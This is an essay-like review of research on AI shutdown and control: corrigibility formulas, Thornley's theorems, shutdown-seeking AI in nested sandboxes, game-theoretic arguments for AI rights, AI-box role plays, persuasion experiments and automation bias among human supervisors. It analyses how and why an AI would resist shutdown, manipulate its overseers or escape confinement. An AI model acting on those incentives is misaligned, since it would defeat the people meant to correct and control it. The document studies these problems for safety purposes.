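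The AI's uncertainty also has to cover the mistake its designers made. Soares and colleagues imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would want to find out. But it would have no doubt about the goal itself, so it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game shows how an AI that is already trying to serve people could support human control. It offers much less reassurance about an AI with unrelated goals, which total control is also meant to handle.

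### Why it is hard to reward an AI for shutting down

Soares and colleagues require more of a corrigible AI than accepting correction and shutdown. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They studied a small part of this problem, an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, that would make the AI shut down when someone pressed the button but give it no reason to prevent or cause a press. The AI should otherwise do its normal work, and any AI it built should obey the button too.

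The obvious design gives the AI its usual score if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the AI expects 10 points from its normal work, its programmers are 50% likely to press the button, and it can influence them by giving up one point of that work. If the reward for shutdown is 3, it expects an average of 6.5 points if it leaves them alone and 8.4 if it cuts the chance of a press to 10%. If the reward is 20, it expects 15 points if it leaves them alone and 18.9 if it raises the chance to 90%, so it might deliberately do something harmful to get them to press the button. It has no reason to interfere either way only when the two scores are close, as with a reward of 10.

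The balance is hard to maintain because the AI's prospects change as it works. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues examined a technique that their co-author had introduced in an earlier paper, Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. It adds a correction to the reward for shutting down. If the AI takes action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*],

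where *U*<sub>N</sub> is the score for normal work and *U*<sub>S</sub> is the score for shutting down properly. The AI therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It still shuts down after a press, because by then the correction is fixed and it can only add to its score through *U*<sub>S</sub>. It also won't sacrifice any normal work to change the chance of a press.

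But an AI with this correction plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the button takes even slightly more effort, it won't do so. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, allows for this kind of failure by distinguishing the AI's decision to obey from whether the AI and all its subagents have shut down.

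The correction also creates an incentive that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the AI will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points on average. The AI could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the AI the same score after a press. The AI therefore gets 10 points either way if it builds the arm, so it builds it. Outside a toy example, the same incentive could lead an AI to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.

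Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a formula that met all their requirements. They also opposed simply adding penalties for deception, because the AI would still have a reason to search for deceptions the penalties didn't cover. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". This is a serious criticism of total control, though an advocate can reply that restraints are needed until someone can reliably build an AI without bad goals.

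### Thornley's theorems and a reply

The results in *Corrigibility* apply to agents that maximise an expected score. Thornley, a philosopher, proved three theorems for a wider class of agents. The first is about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, and does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent or cause a press, depending on which outcome it prefers.

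Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them before either an early or a late shutdown. That makes 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome. For a given shutdown time, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it can also rank any early outcome against any late one, it can be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome. At most six pairs can therefore be ties, and the agent has a preference in the other 30 or more.

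Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. To be useful, an agent should be willing to give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. But if it expects to be shut down before that step, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

Engineers could instead train an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley doubted that they could rely on this, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or might interfere anyway when it had enough to gain. He argued that nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

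Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what it shows about a real emergency. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. He argues that the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and that an AI that cares about people's wishes would also prefer not to defy them. Thorstad grants that an AI may not always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

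This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorems prove that dangerous AI will resist shutdown. But it works only if the AI cares about people or trusts their judgement, and people relying on total control can't assume either.

### An AI with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between "same-length trajectories", meaning possible courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. When the lengths differ, the agent chooses at random.

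An agent can have no preference between two options even after one is slightly improved, which would be impossible if it valued them equally to begin with. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

For example, suppose an AI cares only about making paperclips, and its operators are equally likely to shut it down on Monday or on Friday. It will make 10 paperclips by Monday or 50 by Friday. Interfering with the switch would make the Friday shutdown 90% likely, but would reduce those totals to 9 and 49. An ordinary maximiser expects 30 paperclips if it leaves the switch alone and 45 if it interferes, so it interferes. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same shutdown day. Interfering would leave it with one fewer paperclip whichever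 day it is shut down, so it leaves the switch alone.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. This result would suit a strategy of total control because it holds even if the agent's other goals are bad. However, it guarantees only that the agent won't make sacrifices to change the time of its shutdown, which leaves open what the agent would do if interference required none.

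To train such agents, Thornley would give them less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and would keep them from seeing or remembering their earlier choices. They would then learn to vary the length at random. An agent with gaps in its preferences might accept a series of trades that left it worse off, which would give it a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley answers that the agent could avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave almost as desired in small grid worlds, where the agents move between squares collecting coins. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports further work on simple agents and language models.

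Thorstad objects that these agents would be much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or extend the run and collect 100. An ordinary agent would always extend the run, but Thornley's agent would do so only half the time, for an average of 50.5 coins. The loss grows with the value of the longer run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss because it compares each run with the best possible run of the same length. The loss is probably smaller in jobs where the operators decide how long the agent runs.

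Thornley's approach could also be combined with the off-switch game's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe AI needs both gaps in its preferences and uncertainty about what people want.

### Making shutdown the goal

Some researchers would instead give the AI a reason to want to be shut down. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter discussed the idea in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed it into a safety proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). If an AI with this goal learned how to escape human control, it would shut itself down rather than harm anyone.

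*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a way to get useful work from an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down. If the AI can't achieve that, its secondary goal is to help people. The developers could also promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. An AI too weak to reach its off switch does best by working, while one strong enough to reach it switches itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

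The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a restricted channel. A simple, reliable shutdown button sits between the two sandboxes. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but the inner one only strong enough that they would begin to worry about an AI able to leave it.

Each dangerous ability should give the AI an easy way to reach the button. For example, if developers fear that an AI could manipulate people, they can set it puzzles about what people are thinking and let it out of the inner sandbox if it solves them. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating someone, so that the AI reaches the button before it manipulates anyone. Conitzer's AI would want to set off this tripwire, whereas a system might try to avoid setting off the ones Bostrom describes.

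Conitzer suggests wording the AI's goal as shutting down by pressing the button, quickly and with as little effect on the world as possible. An AI whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to do so without shutting down, and one whose only goal is to shut down might do so destructively.

Conitzer raises several objections himself. The AI might delay its shutdown while it made large changes to the world to ensure that the plan succeeded. If training had taught it to complete every task, it might also finish its secondary goal first. It might waste time looking for ways to shut down, though he expects that developers could get it to give up soon and work.

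The safeguard could also weaken with use. After a shutdown, the developers might make the inner sandbox harder to leave and turn the AI back on. Repeating this would mean running an increasingly capable AI, until it could do serious harm before it could reach the button. A stronger inner sandbox therefore makes the whole system less safe. Competition between developers would make these repeated restarts more likely.

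Conitzer also worries that society might come to rely on a very capable AI that works well for years before suddenly finding a way to the button. Going back to an older model might not help, because if the discovery were widely publicised, that model could use it to shut itself down too. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve at once or never solve.

Soares and colleagues' concern that an AI might provoke people into switching it off also applies here. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious. Conitzer proposes ensuring that any AI able to manipulate people can reach the button more easily without manipulating them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a different failure, in which an AI rewarded during training for steps towards shutdown may come to value the steps themselves and stay on to keep taking them.

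Conitzer gives an informal proof that the valve would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, under four assumptions:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, a weaker combination is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI in the range between the two before they try anything stronger.
- That AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

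In the proof, the AI in the intermediate range shuts itself down, and development ends before anyone builds the dangerous one. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong. They require developers to foresee every dangerous ability, avoid sudden jumps in capability, give the AI the intended goal and heed the warning. He recommends the valve only alongside other safeguards. It could still help developers who had overlooked one dangerous ability, if the AI first gained another that they had anticipated.

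## Arguments that strict control leads to conflict or concentrated power

Thornley, Conitzer and others try to give an AI preferences that make it accept shutdown. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would instead change what it gains by cooperating. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), they argue that current law gives a capable AI with its own goals every reason to fight, because it has nothing to lose. Their model counts "shutdown, retraining, or total control" as attacks on such an AI.

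### Why each side would attack

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can alter or delete it at will. If the AI shares 40% of the developer's goals, the developer would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The prospect of replacement gives the AI a reason to resist, as Omohundro's argument implies. Salib and Goldstein add that the developer gets the benefits of a shutdown, while most of the danger from an AI that fights back falls on other people.

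In one model, humans and AIs are players in a game. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

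Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible, including one in which peace lasts as long as each side trusts the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely used to model conflict and is the hardest case to solve. In their model, threats of punishment such as fines don't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

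The model covers only "moderate-power" AIs, which might win a fight but could also lose it. Salib and Goldstein call an AI low-power if people can reliably control it whatever its goals, and they count GPT-4 as one. An advocate of total control could therefore accept their argument and reply that total control is meant to keep AI low-power. The argument is more troubling if control is weakening, or if nobody can tell whether it still works. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on building dangerous AIs until alignment improves might be wise, but they see many obstacles to it.

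### Why a right to stay on is not enough

The obvious remedy is to give AIs a legal right not to be switched off or deleted. Salib and Goldstein suppose that when humans act against a peaceful AI, this right raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500, because humans can no longer destroy the AI but can still make it work for them nearly all the time. The AI then gets more by obeying than by fighting, which would yield 1,000, and humans get more by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would yield 3,000.

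Under this peace, people's safety depends on continuing to exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

It also depends on the exact numbers. The right only divides the 5,000 that humans would have won by attacking. Humans must keep more than 3,000 and the AI must get more than 1,000, so the total has to exceed 4,000. If a successful attack were worth 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides.

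The AI would also have little reason to trust the promise, because anything it gains from the right comes at the humans' expense. If people expect AIs to grow stronger every year, they have a reason to break the promise and attack while they can still win, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose three other rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue people who harm them. Contracts let both sides gain. For example, a seller who values something at 1 can sell it for 3 to a buyer who values it at 6. Without a court to enforce the deal, either could cheat the other, so they may not trade at all. An AI with contract rights might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals.

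An AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and a right to sue so that people can't bargain with it by threatening to destroy it. A single contract not to fight would be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Small contracts don't have this problem. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights could let AIs gain strength quickly or in secret.

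In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack.

Even then, an AI that keeps trading gets nothing if humans attack it, so its best choice depends on how likely an attack is. If it expects 5,001 from peace, it does better to trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that humans won't attack. That threshold falls to 50% if it expects 6,000, and to about 17% if it expects 10,000. Trade therefore makes peace secure only if it is worth much more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains a stable outcome. They would grant rights before AIs are dangerous, because making that sacrifice would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

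There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had similar abilities, and neither side faced replacement by a newer version, as an AI system might.

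### When one attack ends the game

In the standard theory of repeated games, patience can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. *T* is the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner, *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, and *P* is the payoff when neither does. The discount factor *δ* is how much a point in the next round is worth now.

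Cooperating forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a player who values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat.

This result depends on retaliation, and a side that has lost everything can't retaliate. Suppose the winner of a war keeps all the resources and gets 5 in every later round, while peace gives each side 3. A certain victory is then better than peace, however patient the attacker is. If an attack succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the attacker with nothing, it is worth an average of 5*q* a round, so peace is better only if *q* is below 60%. Patience doesn't change this threshold, but secure data centres and a reliable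 kill switch make peace more likely to be the better choice because they lower *q*. This is a good argument for keeping strong controls even if AIs also have rights.

An attack also ends the game in Salib and Goldstein's model. Trade is the better choice because an attack yields 5,000 once, whereas trade yields 3 each round indefinitely. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would, in general, only mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the AI is very patient. With a discount factor of *δ*, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If *δ* is 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might discount the future heavily.

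It is also questionable whether the payoff from war would be one-off, because an AI that won could keep using what it had seized. Salib and Goldstein's best reply is that war would destroy some of those resources and all the gains from trade. But the gains from trade last only as long as people have something to sell.

### What people could still offer

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once humans have nothing that AIs want. They hope that comparative advantage will keep this a long way off. This is the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour would lose $500 by spending half an hour on her own taxes. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour.

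An AI could similarly hire people to maintain its servers while it did something more valuable. It can copy itself, so its time may not be scarce, but its chips or electricity might be. People don't need specialised AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But if it were short of energy, it might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI can repair a server with a robot that uses 2 units of energy, and a person needs 5 units to stay alive while doing the same repair. The AI would give the person at most 2 units for the work, which isn't enough to survive on, even though both could gain from the deal.

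Peace might leave humans with little even before that point. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% and humans only 8%. Humans might then have to accept a peace that left them with little more than 8%.

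### How rights could weaken human control

An AI that can own property can also buy computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make things worse only if they turn a moderately powerful AI into one that could defeat humans with almost no losses and had no use for them. Without rights, they argue, the moderately powerful AI would have attacked anyway. But humans might have won that fight, and they would lose to the stronger AI. The reply also assumes that control was going to fail. If control would have held, granting rights creates a new danger.

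Salib and Goldstein don't expect rights granted to AIs early to be hard to reverse, because people would unite against AIs after a serious attack. But people need to be able to withdraw an AI's rights, while the AI needs to trust that they won't. Allowing withdrawal only after the AI had broken the law might satisfy both needs, if the AI trusted whoever decided whether it had.

Salib and Goldstein's main safeguard is to attach duties to AIs' rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence. They might also have to log how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Salib and Goldstein also recommend investing in defences, and point out that even an unreliable kill switch would make an attack riskier for the AI. Much of this is total control with a lawful way for AIs to pursue their own goals, and people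 would still have to enforce the restrictions.

Developers may not want to build AIs that have rights. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses whether companies could profit from building them. A company that spent billions training an AI would need some share of the AI's earnings, but the larger that share, the less the AI would gain from peace with humans.

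### The power of whoever is in control

Total control also creates a political danger, because an AI that always obeys is only as safe as the people who give it orders. Dictators have traditionally needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Obedient AIs could do much of their work, so a government or company with sole command of the best systems would depend on far fewer people. Shutdown orders could also be abused to disable a rival's AI.

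Enforcement may require a great deal of surveillance. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an extreme case, he asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. With billions of people able to make one, somebody would probably use it unless the authorities could stop them in time.

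Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" to show what this might take. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to signs of dangerous activity so they can intervene. He suggested that a sufficiently vulnerable world might need such a system, but acknowledged that a despot could use its powers. Salib and Goldstein cite his paper when they discuss how terrorists could misuse AI to cause mass harm without recruiting experts.

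The economist Bryan Caplan described the opposite danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that totalitarian states had weakened partly because people could compare them with freer and richer countries, and that a world government would remove the comparison. New technology could also help such a government find dissidents and stay in power. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least as long. His argument is a serious objection to any control system that has no outside rival and no end date.

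How much surveillance AI control needs depends on how easily people can build and run dangerous systems. If only a few huge data centres have enough computing power, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone. But if the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, about a thousandth of the original amount would be enough after ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch far more people, or accept that some dangerous systems would escape notice. International enforcement would add to these surveillance powers.

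Advocates can reply that Aguirre's caps on compute apply to hardware and large developers, which are easier to watch than private conversations. Bostrom's imagined system would blur intimate images, could hide people's identities until an investigation needed them, and would monitor the officers as well as the public. Governments could also divide power among officials, as compartmentalised deployment divides it among AIs and their users. One body might grant licences, another might inspect laboratories, and a court might hear appeals. The powers could also lapse unless a legislature renewed them.

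In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address at the Vatican in October 2026, Pope Leo XIV called for independent oversight of AI and effective international institutions. He wanted people to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, and to obtain a remedy if it harmed them. Like controls on AI itself, these safeguards are more likely to work if they are in place early, before anyone gains sole command of very capable systems.

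### The benefits people would forgo

Strict control also delays or prevents useful work. About 60 million people die each year. If controls held back medical advances that would have prevented 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 3 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save slightly more than 3 million lives on average. By this simple calculation, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by at least 0.04 points, and a ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about 0.4 points.

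The argument from forgone benefits is therefore fairly weak against controls that make a global catastrophe noticeably less likely, but much stronger against the same controls on AIs that could never cause one. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. However, delay saves nobody if it only postpones the same risk, and the people who would die waiting for treatment are easier to identify than those a safer AI might save.

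Restricted release can reduce the loss, but it may give a few organisations most of the benefit. Leo XIV's address supports both restriction and the concern about who benefits. He values a reliable system above an extremely powerful one whose consequences people can't foresee or control. But he also says that justice requires sharing the benefits of innovation, including medical care and knowledge, especially with those most in need.

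### Whether confinement could wrong an AI

Total control would also be morally questionable if AIs had interests of their own. Developers might then do wrong by confining them, erasing their memories between tests, or training them to want to be shut down. This could happen on a very large scale, because a developer can run many copies of one model.

Nobody knows whether any AI has interests that matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether subjective experience is enough to make a being matter morally, or whether it must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. Some think having goals may be enough. Scientists also disagree about what produces consciousness, and their theories variously emphasise information flow, quantum effects in the brain or the body's relation to the world. Salib and Goldstein doubt that lawmakers can settle these questions, and point to factory farming as evidence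 that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so would require sacrifices. They suggest that rights granted for human safety might also protect AIs' welfare, because an AI that could own property and make contracts could pursue whatever was good for it.

Confining an AI can be acceptable even when nobody knows whether it has interests. Societies quarantine people to prevent serious harm, but accept a duty to treat them well and to keep the quarantine no longer than necessary. Similarly, a developer could keep the weights of an AI it had switched off, so that it could be restarted later, and avoid training methods that might cause suffering. These precautions are a small burden compared with the risk of releasing an AI that might be dangerous. The moral objection is stronger against permanent confinement than against temporary confinement, especially if nobody plans to investigate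 whether the AI has interests.

Pope Leo XIV rejects the idea that AIs have such interests. He calls machines tools rather than persons, and says they have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He warns, in the official English text, that granting AIs rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility". People harmed by an AI might then have to seek redress from "a faceless entity". The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) quotes and endorses this text in *Report from the Vatican*.

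His argument about responsibility doesn't depend on whether AIs can feel. If an AI could own property and be sued, its developer might blame the AI for any harm, and the AI might have no money left to pay the victim. Salib and Goldstein would reply that an AI with property at least has something to lose. But the law already treats companies as legal persons while letting courts punish directors for their own crimes. A law that gave AIs contract and property rights could likewise hold developers liable for what their AIs did and require them to carry enough insurance to pay the victims.

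## Experiments on people as guards and supervisors of AI

Every part of total control relies on people at some point, whether to approve an agent's request, refuse to release a confined model, or order a shutdown. Their error rate matters even if the AI is trying to serve them, because a very confident robot in the off-switch game does better by overriding people who make even a few mistakes.

### The AI-box role plays

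In 2002 the AI theorist Yudkowsky ran two games to answer people who said that no AI could talk them into letting it out. He played a confined AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none. The gatekeeper would earn $10 for holding out in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. Both gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, let him out.

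Few other results are known. Bloom and Multicore count five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by another player, Justin Corwin, and report that both won many games but not all. According to a personal blog post, *AI in a Box Experiment*, Yudkowsky won only one of three later games, which would bring his record to three wins in five. Even if his opponents had been a random sample of guards, this record would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

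Yudkowsky's opponents were not a random sample, because they came to him and he adopted a policy of playing only people who recommended boxing and couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. His rules also forbid either player to reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to stop readers from deciding that the winning argument would never have worked on them. But because of this secrecy, outsiders can't check how seriously the gatekeepers took the game, or whether the same argument might move a guard who faced real danger. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

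The rules make the gatekeeper's job easier than a real guard's in some ways and harder in others. The AI player is only human, can't offer real money, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into releasing it. However, the gatekeeper has to keep talking, can't consult anyone, and must accept the AI player's account of any test, such as whether a supposed cure for cancer works. A reader commenting on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, pointed out that a real guard could think overnight and ask other people. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but left that to others. The games therefore support only the conclusion that some people who expect to refuse will change their minds during a conversation.

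### Persuasion by language models

Controlled experiments on persuasion have much larger samples and proper comparison groups. In the earlier ones, AI had no clear advantage over humans. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely, though, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old.

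In later studies, AI was more persuasive than people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 12,988 people. On immigration, chatbots shifted opinion by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most and couldn't respond to viewers, so the comparison favours the chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which AIs were more persuasive than human experts when both argued in live text chats. In four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and they disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't use AI-written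 text.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 19 models and 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Both had a greater effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. Developers can choose not to train models this way, which helps with control. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a guard shouldn't assume an AI is right because it seems to know the facts.

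Most of these experiments measured opinions, which people can change without consequence. A guard has orders to refuse, a job to lose, and usually some warning that the AI may be dishonest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closer to the guard's situation because it measured behaviour. Conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most did not reliably win the most signatures, so a shift in opinion is a poor guide even to this small act. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI and paid humans influenced people's quiz answers. For the 708 participants whom Hölbling and colleagues took from this work, the outcome was whether they complied,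 which is closer to a guard's decision than an opinion is.

But signing a petition or changing a quiz answer doesn't break any rules. The share of guards who would break a rule is presumably much smaller than 10%, though these studies don't show how much smaller, and an AI that talks to hundreds of guards may need to persuade only one of them.

### How often people accept wrong advice

An AI may not have to persuade its supervisor, because people sometimes approve whatever a machine recommends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag.

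*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the first kind of error among pathology experts, who judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from their first judgement to the AI's 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The advice therefore led to nine more wrong judgements than the experts would have made alone, an increase of 1.6 percentage points.

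The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). That figure understates the danger of a bad recommendation, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. If its advice had been wrong in 140 of them, for example, the experts would have given up a right answer in 27% of those cases.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The difference may come from training or from the kind of person who becomes a cadet. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

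For a guard, refusing a harmless request is a safer mistake than approving a dangerous one, but it still has a drawback. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous, a guard who stops nine of those ten and refuses 5% of the harmless requests will make about 59 refusals, of which about 50 will be mistaken. Managers who see mostly mistaken refusals may tell the guard to approve more. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests of supervisors should measure both how well they catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

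Laboratory experiments may overstate how often people make errors in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. The evidence was much weaker among experts doing work they knew. But a guard who has watched an agent behave well for a year has more reason to relax than someone in a one-hour experiment. Reliance on a tool can also fade over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

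Green (2021) reviewed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that these policies can let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. An official who signs off on thousands of machine decisions takes the blame for them without really controlling them. Green proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and that the public then review and approve its use. Applied to total control, this would mean testing the guards as well as the model before relying on either.

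### What improves supervision

Having the AI explain its recommendations often fails to prevent over-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises several such experiments, adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For example, a guard can check a proposed payment against an invoice in seconds, but can't easily check a plan for reorganising a company.

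Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps, because they can then compare it with their own judgement. But the pathologists made first judgements too, and still gave up 38 correct ones. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. An approval screen is therefore badly designed if "yes" takes one click and "no" requires a written reason.

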